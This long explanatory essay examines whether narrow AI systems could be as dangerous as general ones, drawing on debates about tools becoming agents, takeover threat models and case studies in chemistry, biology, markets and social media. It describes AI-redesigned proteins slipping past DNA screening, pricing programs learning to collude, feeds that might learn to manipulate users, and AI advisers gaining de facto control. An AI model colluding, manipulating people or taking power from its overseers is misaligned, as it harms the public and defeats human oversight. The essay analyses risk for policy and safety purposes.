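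Gwern's second reply is that agents become more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and what to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appear in those records. He adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

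AlphaGo also shows the limits of this argument, because it gained agency but still played only Go. If Gwern is right, competition will turn many narrow tools into narrow agents, which is a problem for Yampolskiy and Bengio. It need not be much of a problem for Aguirre, as long as the agents stay narrow.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could end up acting as an agent. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be exceptionally capable, so the best plan will often be to let it act. A narrow tool is less exposed to this problem than a general adviser, because a program that only plans delivery routes cannot represent "put the AI in charge" as an option.

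Companies also have a commercial reason to build broad systems. Aguirre notes that a company with a general system can try to sell to every industry at once instead of choosing one. Yampolskiy told his audience that much current development aims at a "drop-in employee", able to learn and do many different jobs within an organisation. That goal requires both breadth and agency. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't simply decide to produce a docile tool, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not they want this.

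Drexler answers that customers want a service and don't care whether one general agent provides it. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers can combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. Since one of the services is developing new services, the collection can keep expanding to meet demand, and a general agent would offer nothing extra to justify its risks. Drexler's services can include agents with bounded tasks, so he can accept much of what Gwern says about the advantages of agents.

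He also concedes that competition may push people to hand over decisions where speed matters, as in battle or on financial markets. He expects them to keep control of strategy, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and they can evaluate the advice they get. The history of advanced chess is a reason to doubt that leaders will remain able to tell good advice from bad, and Gwern warns that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

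Industry practice so far gives each side some support. In 2019 Drexler described an industry that built fairly narrow systems and joined them together. By 2026, if Acemoglu's account is right, the leading companies were adapting one large model to many jobs. But cost still favours specialisation in some cases. Aguirre reports that developers already make smaller, more specialised versions of large models because these are cheaper to run, and that AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. The contest entry predicts that a thousand narrow networks would beat one AGI with the same data and computing power, but offers no test of this.

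Drexler doesn't rely on incentives alone to prevent AGI. He expects someone to build it unless others actively stop them, because so many people want to, and he accepts that widespread, capable AI services would make building it easier.

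## The case that narrow systems that learn can be as dangerous

Narrow systems are the safer kind only if a system needs breadth to do great harm. Several writers on AI risk doubt that it does. They start from different assumptions, but their points fit together as one argument in five steps:

1. A catastrophe requires only some abilities, not all of them.
2. A system can exceed people in one of those abilities and lack the rest.
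3. A system that learns can find solutions that its designers don't know and can't check in time.
4. People, institutions or other software can supply the abilities it lacks.
5. The severity of the harm therefore depends on the system's peak ability and its reach, and not on its breadth.

Reach here means how many people or machines the system's outputs affect. A mediocre program that runs on a billion phones has far more reach than a highly capable one on a single disconnected computer.

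### A medicine system with the wrong target

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, imagined a system that designs medicines extremely well and has no information beyond biological and epidemiological research. Its developers tell it to reduce human mortality fifty years from now. If the target counts deaths, the system could meet it disastrously by shrinking the population. A country of 50 million people with a death rate of 1 per cent has 500,000 deaths a year. If its population fell to 5 million and the rate stayed the same, it would have 50,000, which would count as a 90 per cent improvement even though nobody was any healthier.

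The system only has to be very good at its task to be dangerous. It doesn't have to be hostile to people or skilled at politics or hacking. Tests before approval that last a few years may miss harm that appears later.

Developers could remove this particular flaw by choosing a better target, such as a lower chance of death for each person now alive. In the comments on *Another type of intelligence explosion*, a follow-up by Armstrong, a critic objects that nobody would give a biochemistry system such a sweeping goal. Developers would instead ask it for a protein that binds to a certain molecule. The reply is that biochemistry, epidemiology and a flawed measure of health would be enough to produce the problem. The critic answers that working out a drug's effects on a real population is already a general skill. That seems only half right, because epidemiology is a specialised field too. The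 dangerous system covers two or three fields instead of one, which is still far from general.

Asking the system what its medicine would do might also fail to reveal the danger. A program with no model of human minds cannot plan a lie, but it could still give a true answer that misled everyone. It could correctly predict far fewer deaths in fifty years, and somebody would have to think to ask how many people would still be alive. The example therefore requires careless developers, who are not rare, as well as a capable system.

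### How much general intelligence a dangerous system needs

Armstrong's example belongs to a wider argument about whether general intelligence is the best way to get things done. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, from the same month, points out that AI researchers had expected general systems since the 1950s but had mostly built narrow ones. Programs won at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! without general intelligence. The article suggests that a generalist may perform far worse than a specialist that took the same effort to build.

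Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, replied with an argument from evolution. People can specialise in chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields. If specialised minds were generally the better design, specialised species should have filled those niches before humans came along. The discussion that followed didn't settle the matter. Most animal minds are highly specialised, and humans may have succeeded because even a little understanding and planning is very useful.

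Armstrong then added a simple model to the article. It has three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. The model multiplies the three scores to get a system's power, which reflects Wei Dai's point that a serious weakness leaves a system open to defeat. It also assumes that the following three systems take equal effort to build.

| System | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
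|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Extreme specialist | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The extreme specialist is the most powerful, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the same effort had raised its best score to 30 instead of 100, its power would be 750, less than the generalist's. The model shows that a lopsided system could be the most powerful one for a given amount of effort. Whether any real system is like this depends on how hard each ability is to build, which the model can't establish.

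Armstrong's model also counts against pure narrowness, since it gives a system with scores of 100, 0 and 0 no power. So he concludes only that the most dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" and an overwhelming advantage in one field. In the follow-up, he reports that he and Wei Dai agreed that some general intelligence is a great advantage, possibly with diminishing returns.

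If the extreme specialist's two weak scores rose from 5 to 10, its power would quadruple to 10,000, yet it would be no better in those fields than the unimpressive generalist. *Another type of intelligence explosion* warns that developers who watch only for a sudden jump in a system's speciality could miss such a change. One commenter suggests regularly giving every AI simple tests in many fields. A narrow system should fail nearly all of them, so its developers would have reason to look closely if it began to pass.

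### Crucial capabilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala argues that a system with only the abilities needed to take over the world would be just as much of a problem as a superintelligence, though it wouldn't count as one. The usual case for worrying about superintelligence assumes a system that outdoes people at everything. Sotala concentrates instead on three crucial capabilities that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

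The level at which a crucial capability becomes dangerous depends on the world as well as the system. A given skill at attacking computer networks matters less where the defences are good. Some people can already cause a catastrophe with ordinary intelligence, and Sotala's example is whoever has authority over a nuclear arsenal. Such a person is dangerous because of what they control, which supports the fifth step's emphasis on reach.

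Sotala also uses a lower threshold for danger. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources that would allow an AI to achieve "complete world domination". Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which he defines as serious damage to human well-being around the world, with at least ten million deaths. The two kinds of advantage can be connected, because a catastrophe may weaken the institutions that would have to contain the next dangerous project.

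The distinction makes the first step much easier to defend. Holding power over the whole world means dealing with armies, economies and resistance for years, while causing a single terrible event may take much less. But anyone who accepts the argument on these terms has accepted only that a narrow system could be as dangerous as a general one by the "major" standard, not by the "decisive" one.

Sotala's argument also doesn't cover systems like AlphaZero. He is writing about AGIs that lack some abilities, including what he calls a "dumb" AGI, and in most of his scenarios the AI acts for itself. He shows that a dangerous system need not be good at everything, but not whether a system that is good at only one thing could be dangerous. The answer probably differs between his three capabilities. Designing molecules is a technical field that a specialized system could master in isolation. Manipulating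 people well requires language, some psychology and knowledge of how a particular society works, so a system that excelled at it would already be rather broad.

The second step is easier to defend as a general claim, since AlphaZero's chess network is already an example. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that broader AI systems will also be uneven, superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others. Such a system could be dangerous because of what it does well or what it gets wrong.

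### What learning adds

A program written by hand, like Deep Blue, contains its authors' knowledge. Anyone writing such a program for a dangerous field would first have to find experts who already knew most of what made the field dangerous. The program might apply their knowledge faster or let less skilled people use it, but it would start with no knowledge that the experts lacked.

A system that learns can go beyond what its designers know, as AlphaZero did in chess. The same kind of training on biological or financial data could in principle find things that no biologist or trader knows. The system's designers would have no list of what it had learned.

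A program that doesn't learn can also do things its makers didn't foresee. Bostrom warned that a powerful enough search inside a tool may find solutions that its users never intended, even if the tool only displays its results. When the rules are written by hand, people can trace a strange result back to the rule that favoured it. A mistake is much harder to find in a trained network, because its standard for judging solutions is spread over millions of numbers.

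*Tools versus agents* imagines a tool that ranks possible plans for a badly specified goal. The list starts with several ways of killing everyone, continues with ways of lobotomising everyone, and may never reach a humane option. The article points out that the list would still be useful, because the developers would see that they had specified the goal badly and could try again. But this only works if they can understand the options and read them safely. They could easily reject a plan headed "kill all humans", but the description of a dangerous new molecule would not come with such a label.

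How much this matters depends on how hard a solution is to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line without knowing how anyone found it. In fields like these, people can safely accept a solution they could never have found themselves. But if a medicine's side effects take twenty years to appear, a three-year trial can't observe them directly, so users must either wait or trust a prediction.

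Rare harms are also hard to catch, and they affect more people as a system's reach grows. If a medicine seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74 per cent chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 patients will be injured. If doctors then gave the medicine to 100 million people, about 10,000 would suffer the injury, even though the risk to each patient had not changed.

The third step therefore holds where consequences are slow, rare or hard to interpret, and fails where an easy, reliable check exists. One reader's comment on the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate, discussed below, proposes that developers withhold enough information about human biology and the physical world to prevent a narrow system from planning a takeover, and use only its solutions that they can verify. This is sensible, but it would rule out many of the solutions people most want, which are valuable partly because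 nobody knows how to judge them.

### Outputs that are dangerous in themselves

In a written debate in 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far narrow systems could go before general ones arrived. Ngo pointed out that programs had mastered chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding with far less generality than people had expected. He thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

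Yudkowsky did not strongly object to part of this. He could imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, without the world ending. He was much less comfortable with an AI that could design tiny machines for protein-based factories to build. He called these problems different in kind and thought it "no coincidence" that only the second offered a way to change the course of history.

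So a system's danger depends partly on what its outputs can do. A proof has no direct physical effect, though it may eventually have practical uses, while a working design for a powerful machine or organism needs only someone to build it. Two equally narrow systems can therefore differ enormously in danger.

Yudkowsky may not support the whole argument, however. He asked Ngo what restricted set of questions could be enough to save the world "without dangerously generalizing internal engines". In other words, he suspects that any system able to answer such questions would be general internally, even if people used it for one purpose. He would then accept that the outputs were dangerous but deny that a truly narrow system could produce the most dangerous ones.

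Ngo sees more of a continuum. He argued that to memorise ever more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly, and that if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. On this view, a system could understand a great deal in one area and not much elsewhere. Ngo and Yudkowsky differ most over hard scientific problems, where Ngo expects narrow systems to keep succeeding and Yudkowsky does not. On either account, a system built for a narrow task may not be narrow itself.

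In the debate, Yudkowsky also dismissed the difference between agents and systems that make plans without carrying them out, because someone could turn a planner into an agent by connecting its outputs to a motor. That is true of a planner that already understands the whole situation, but a program that designs one component would need much more than that to become an agent.

### When people supply what is missing

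The fourth step is that a person can supply the rest. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* observes that even a purely narrow tool becomes the dangerous type, strong in one field and passable in others, once a human uses it, and so doesn't think such tools are safe. In the model, a person who scores 10 for each kind of intelligence has a power of 1,000. If a tool raised the scientific score to 100 and the person supplied the other two, their joint power would be 10,000, even though the tool's power alone was zero.

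This assumes that the person can make full use of the tool, but combinations often work less well than that. In the article's example, joining a social specialist to a spatial one gives scores of only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. Someone in the discussion describes an expedition like Columbus's, where one specialist could advise on winning over royal patrons, another on inspecting the ships and a third on testing the crew. Somebody still has to decide how much time to give each task, which people do all the time but software may find difficult.

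A human planner can provide the goals, long-term plans and understanding of power that many accounts of AI risk say a system must have before it becomes dangerous. The person decides when to act, when to hide and what to do if something goes wrong, while the system does the part that people can't. The goals and strategy behind Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, came entirely from its makers. A capable AI model would also be easy to copy, unlike a centrifuge or a bomb.

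A partnership between people and narrow systems has weaknesses that a single general agent might not. One person can direct only so many systems. People who work together also have to communicate, buy equipment and pay each other, which leaves evidence that police and intelligence services can look for. Existing laws and access controls also apply to the people involved.

The human partner does not have to be malicious either. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it, and the AI is in charge in practice. Sotala has a strategic adviser in mind, which would have to be fairly broad, but an organisation could defer in the same way to a program that only sets prices or approves loans. The program would then have the organisation's full power over that one kind of decision.

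Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* (2025) puts the case briefly for general readers. An expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs a model with powerful biological abilities, and it makes no difference whether the model can do anything else. The article says much the same about large cyberattacks, and remarks that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly." It also worries about harm without malice, such as chatbots that flatter vulnerable users. (Specialised systems have already caused or come close to causing harm in several fields, which the next section describes.)

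The toddler comparison leaves out what the expert contributes. In the biological example, the expert has the training, the laboratory and the motive, and must also avoid getting caught, so the system shouldn't be blamed for the whole catastrophe. It should be judged by how much more harm the same person could do with it than without it. A program that repeats what the expert already knows adds little, but a learner that solves the one problem the expert couldn't solve might make the catastrophe possible. The third and fourth steps are therefore much stronger together than apart.

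### Whether one ability could be enough to take power

Many sceptics about AI takeover think the difficulty of defeating humanity gets too little attention. They argue that an AI would have to both want to kill or enslave everyone and be able to do it. Most minds, including all eight billion human ones, fall far short of that ability.

To hit it, an AI would presumably need to be close to the best in the world at strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering, research and running large organisations, among other things. No human is that good at all of them. If six such skills were independent, the chance that a given person was in the top thousandth for every one would be one in 10¹⁸. But the skills are not independent, and benchmark scores suggest that the abilities of general AI models tend to rise together. The calculation is therefore poor evidence that a general AI could never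 hit it. The need for so many skills is a much stronger objection when the system is confined to one field.

A team of narrow systems might outperform one general system, just as the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner would beat the winner of an Olympic triathlon in a relay. Sceptics find this reassuring because people would manage the team and could replace a manager that misbehaved, though it is less reassuring if the manager is a person who wants to misuse the systems.

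Another objection is that a narrow system does not foresee how people will respond. A critic commenting on *Another type of intelligence explosion* considers a general AI threatening mainly because it could understand enough about the world to defend its goals. The critic compares a narrow AI to a bulldozer with a brick on the accelerator, which would be "a screwup, not a species ending event" because it might hurt some people but someone would stop it.

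A narrow system also has only one kind of plan. Suppose each of five quite different plans has a 20 per cent chance of success. A general system that could try all five would have a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, rather than 20 per cent, provided that failures didn't put people on their guard.

This objection works well against harm that develops slowly and in plain sight, when regulators have time to withdraw a medicine or engineers to disconnect a server. It works less well if the damage is complete before anyone notices, because then there are no countermeasures for the system to foresee. Unlike a bulldozer, a faulty program may also be running in a million places at once.

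Sceptics also expect failed attempts to act as warnings. If a rogue AI killed ten million people before someone stopped it, governments would tighten controls and the next attempt would be harder. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to doubt that the worst outcome is likely. But ten million deaths is Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe, so the sceptics and Sotala could expect the same events and disagree only about whether they are reassuring.

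### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The fifth step is most convincing for misuse. A person who already has a plan needs help with the parts that are too difficult, and a specialist system may help more with those than a general one. Breadth can still increase the danger by replacing human partners. Someone who has only a molecule-design program must learn to do everything else or find people who can, while someone with a capable general assistant might not have to. A general system could therefore enable more people to cause a catastrophe, even if it were no better than the specialist system at the hardest part.

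For accidents, the argument holds only if the system affects many people and the fault goes unnoticed until the damage is serious. Armstrong's medicine system meets both conditions, and a program that controls prices or electricity for a whole country might too. A general system has more ways to fail, but its failures are not necessarily worse than those of these narrow systems.

Narrow systems mostly don't pose the same risk of loss of control as general ones. Transformer itself lists loss of control among the risks that do rely on AGI. Ngo likewise said in 2021 that most of his estimated probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error without a tightly bounded task. A narrow system can do irreversible harm, and people can become too dependent on it to switch it off, but the system doesn't act to stop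 them in either case. If the authorities banned Armstrong's medicine, the program that designed it would not hide copies of itself or bribe an inspector. It has no information about inspectors, and any further harm would depend on people continuing to use the medicine.

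## Harm from specialised systems in chemistry, biology, markets and social media

Specialised programs have caused large losses in financial markets, and a feed-ranking system has shifted some social media users' political opinions. In chemistry and biology, the public evidence comes mainly from demonstrations in which researchers tested what a system could propose and sometimes whether its proposals worked. The argument that a narrow system could be as dangerous as a general one assumes that the system has very high ability in one field, learned knowledge, wide reach, and people who supply what it lacks. None of the best-documented cases combines all four.

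### A drug-discovery program that proposed toxic molecules

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to talk about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists had never considered the question, so to prepare the talk they set their software to look for harmful molecules instead of useful ones. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on an ordinary computer. They included known chemical weapons and many new substances that the software predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and three co-authors published an account in 2022.

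The software was narrow. It had no information about weapons programmes or governments, and the harmful aim came entirely from people. Urbina remarked that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The ability that makes such a program useful to medicine also makes it dangerous. The case supports the claim that a system can be strong in one hazardous field and have no ability in any other. It also gives some support to the claim about learned knowledge, since the program proposed molecules that its makers had not thought of.

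But these were only predictions. The team made none of the molecules and decided not to narrow down the list or test anything. The exercise did not show that anyone could produce the new substances, keep them stable or deliver them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory was not possible in practice.

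If one prediction in a hundred were right, a list of 40,000 would contain 400 real poisons, but nobody could tell which they were without making and testing a great many candidates. The difficulty of checking a learned system's solutions therefore also hinders anyone who wants to misuse it. Anyone looking for a chemical weapon can already choose from the known ones, so the extra harm from 40,000 unverified suggestions may be small. A government with its own laboratories could make more use of them than a lone criminal.

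The work that followed was mostly on policy. The researchers briefed the White House, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists their proposals, which include tighter control over access to models and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought that regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology could help make a weapon.

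The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans them, later set up a working group on AI. In its final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group takes the 2022 study as a sign that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemistry. It is more concerned about connecting design software to automated laboratories, which could do some of the work that now requires a chemist's practical skill. Most of these laboratories are still in advanced research settings, and the group finds it hard to predict how they will develop in the long term. It recommends that the OPCW watch them closely and keep a list of companies that offer chemical design tools, with particular attention to those that don't verify their users' identities.

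The same ability can help defenders. OPCW experts suggest using AI to predict the properties of banned chemicals about which little is public, so that inspectors can choose the right detectors and protective equipment before anyone uses the chemicals.

### Altered proteins and DNA screening

Biological design tools are models trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or propose molecules or genomes. Most of their proposals exist only as computer files until someone makes them. Many researchers order the necessary DNA from commercial suppliers, which use software to check orders for dangerous sequences.

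In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether biosecurity screening software could detect proteins that AI had altered. They used open-source design tools to generate variants of known dangerous proteins (more than 75,000, according to heise online's *Study*) and ran them through four commercial screening systems, which missed thousands.

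*The Paraphrase Project*, a page by co-author Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, describes how the team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and improve the software. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the updated systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The team ran the whole study on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked as proteins, and some of those the software missed may have been harmless.

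This illustrates Sotala's point that the level at which an ability becomes dangerous depends on the defences. Screening improved between the two trials and the design tools did not, so the risk from the tools fell. It also supports the claim about learned knowledge more directly than the chemistry case does. The people who wrote the original checks had a reasonable idea of what a dangerous order looked like, but the tools produced designs that fell outside it.

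The patch was possible because researchers found the gap and told the companies about it. Comments collected by the Science Media Centre raise the harder problem of recognising a dangerous protein that isn't a variant of any known one. Better software also has no effect on suppliers that don't screen. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening of DNA orders compulsory.

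### Working genomes from a model of DNA

In 2025 King, Driscoll and colleagues went further and tested their designs in a laboratory. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, they used models trained on DNA, much as chatbots are trained on text, to design complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, the models generated about 300 candidates, 16 of which produced viruses that could infect their target bacterium. Some killed it faster than the natural virus the team had based its work on.

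This is the best evidence so far that a specialised learner can find things its designers don't know in a field where the results have physical effects. No biologist gave the model rules for assembling a working genome. One of the new viruses packaged its DNA with a protein from a distant relative, which King and colleagues confirmed by imaging its structure. The test was also demanding, because a virus either infects the bacterium or doesn't, whereas a toxicity score could be wrong.

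About 95 per cent of the designs failed, though, and finding the ones that worked took a team able to build and test hundreds of genomes. The team started from a tiny virus that scientists had studied for decades. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. The phage study does not contradict this, because making a virus that infects one laboratory bacterium is a much smaller problem than predicting how an unfamiliar virus would behave in people or spread between them.

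The team also excluded viruses that cause disease in people from the training data. This applies Drexler's idea of limiting a system by limiting its information, and it is much more practical here than for a translator, because a model can learn a lot about phages without data on human viruses. But the restriction depends on the developers, and others could choose differently with a similar model. The experiment also did not test how well the restriction would hold.

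### How many tools are a concern

RAND, a policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to survey the whole field of AI-enabled biological tools. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that they found 1,131 tools, in categories from protein engineering to experimental design, and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They considered how much each tool's abilities could help with misuse, how mature the tool was, and how easy it was to obtain.

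| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

These percentages apply only to the 57 shortlisted tools. The researchers picked those tools for being advanced, so the 23 per cent rated red cannot be extrapolated to all 1,131. The ratings are also judgements about what the tools could contribute to, not measurements of harm. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* states that such assessments are mostly static and describes a plan to update them continuously.

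More than 60 per cent of the red tools in the index are open source, and the 57 finalists come from 24 countries. Zakaria points out that many biological tools need only modest computing power, and that nobody can recall one after its release. A specialised tool can therefore spread as widely as a general model, or more widely if the general model runs only on its owner's computers. However, someone who can download a tool may not be able to use it well.

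Opinions about the overall danger have changed since December 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the published research, found no immediate risk from either language models or biological tools, and called many of the existing studies speculative. The screening study and the phage genomes came later, but Teran describes progress in biological tools in the spring of 2026 as "steady, incremental". By August 2026, RAND was recommending nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), they include protecting some of the biological tools and datasets that medical researchers now rely on.

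Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the most immediate risk of misuse is that AI lowers the barriers to existing work. If so, the most advanced design tools may not be the most dangerous in the near term.

### Laboratory skill and the trial with novices

All these biological risks depend on someone doing the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help people with little laboratory experience. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

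The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and they had to work out which materials they needed. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

Too few people succeeded for the result to show that the models were useless. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the language-model group would finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

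The models may have helped with parts of the work. In one core task, growing cells, 69 per cent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and at 21 of them a larger share of the language-model group reached the stage. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

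The models of 2025 probably gave novices modest help, but did not turn them into competent virologists. Tests on paper would have suggested a larger effect. NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported from work with 21 experts in late 2025 that language models performed at expert level in biology. But in the laboratory, the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question.

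*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, though this was supposed to require a mentor, but more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the full sequence.

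A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of their tasks were simplified. But they worked alone for four hours a day, and the models they used are now well over a year old. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general AI agents can now operate biological tools and laboratory equipment, which could reduce the need for a skilled person.

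The trial limits the claim that people can supply whatever a narrow system lacks. A design tool leaves its user with most of the practical work, and in 2025 most novices could not do that work even with advice from a general assistant. A trained biologist might do far better with the same tool, but the trial included none. The danger from these tools therefore depends heavily on who uses them.

### The flash crash of 2010

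The chemical and biological systems were highly capable, but their outputs could affect the world only if people acted on them. In financial markets, programs can act directly and thousands of times a second, so even quite simple ones can do damage.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its previous close, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. The two main American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their explanation that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the American share market. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

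That rule works badly when trading volume rises but demand for the contracts does not. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If volume rose to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. Roughly this happened when high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their overall holdings. The selling program sold faster in response, just as it would have if demand had risen.

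The panic spread to individual shares. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The slide in the futures market stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading there for five seconds.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their usual behaviour when prices fell, so they made the crash worse but did not start it. American authorities later prosecuted Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders he intended to cancel, and said he had contributed to the order imbalance that day. None of these explanations depends on a program having learned anything, and the selling program followed a simple rule.

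The crash therefore supports the claim about reach but none of the claims about intelligence. The same is true of a smaller disaster in August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. A faulty update revived some old code, which did nothing sophisticated but sent out millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

Speed and reach also explain why nobody could intervene by hand. A supervisor who needed a minute to understand the problem could not have acted within those 14 seconds. But a five-second pause that required no understanding worked well, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Markets can undo some mistakes this way, but the same degree of automation is much more dangerous where the harm is irreversible, as it is when a pathogen is released.

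Learning can add a different kind of harm to markets. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which simple learning programs set prices against each other. Each program was designed only to earn as much as it could, and the programs could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. This supports the claim about learned knowledge, at least in simulation. The harm would be easy to miss because customers would pay only a little more.

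### Whether feeds learn to change their users

A feed-ranking system decides which posts a social media user sees first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that such systems do more than find what people like. If a system is rewarded for clicks, it can also do well by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system would learn to push its users towards extremes, without needing to understand politics.

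Russell claims both that feeds change people's opinions and that the systems behind them have learned to do this because it improves the score they are trained to maximise. These two claims need different evidence.

Whether training rewards a social media system for changing a user depends on how far ahead it counts clicks. Suppose post A has a 10 per cent chance of a click and leaves the user as she was, with a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each of the next 100 posts. Post B has only an 8 per cent chance, but would change her so that her chance of clicking on each later post rose to 12 per cent. A system that learned to maximise the next click would choose A. A system that learned to maximise total clicks over all 101 posts would choose B, because changing her would raise the expected total from 10.1 to 12.08.

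Many ranking systems are closer to the first kind, since they predict a user's immediate reaction to each post. But companies also test new versions of a feed on some of their users and keep the versions that increase use over weeks or months. This process could favour a feed that changes people even if no single program planned it. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) showed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that systems trained to look further ahead can learn to shift the preferences of simulated users. Outsiders have not established that any company's feed has learned to do this to real users.

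Field experiments can test whether feeds change opinions. Two of the largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues kept the ranking but cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

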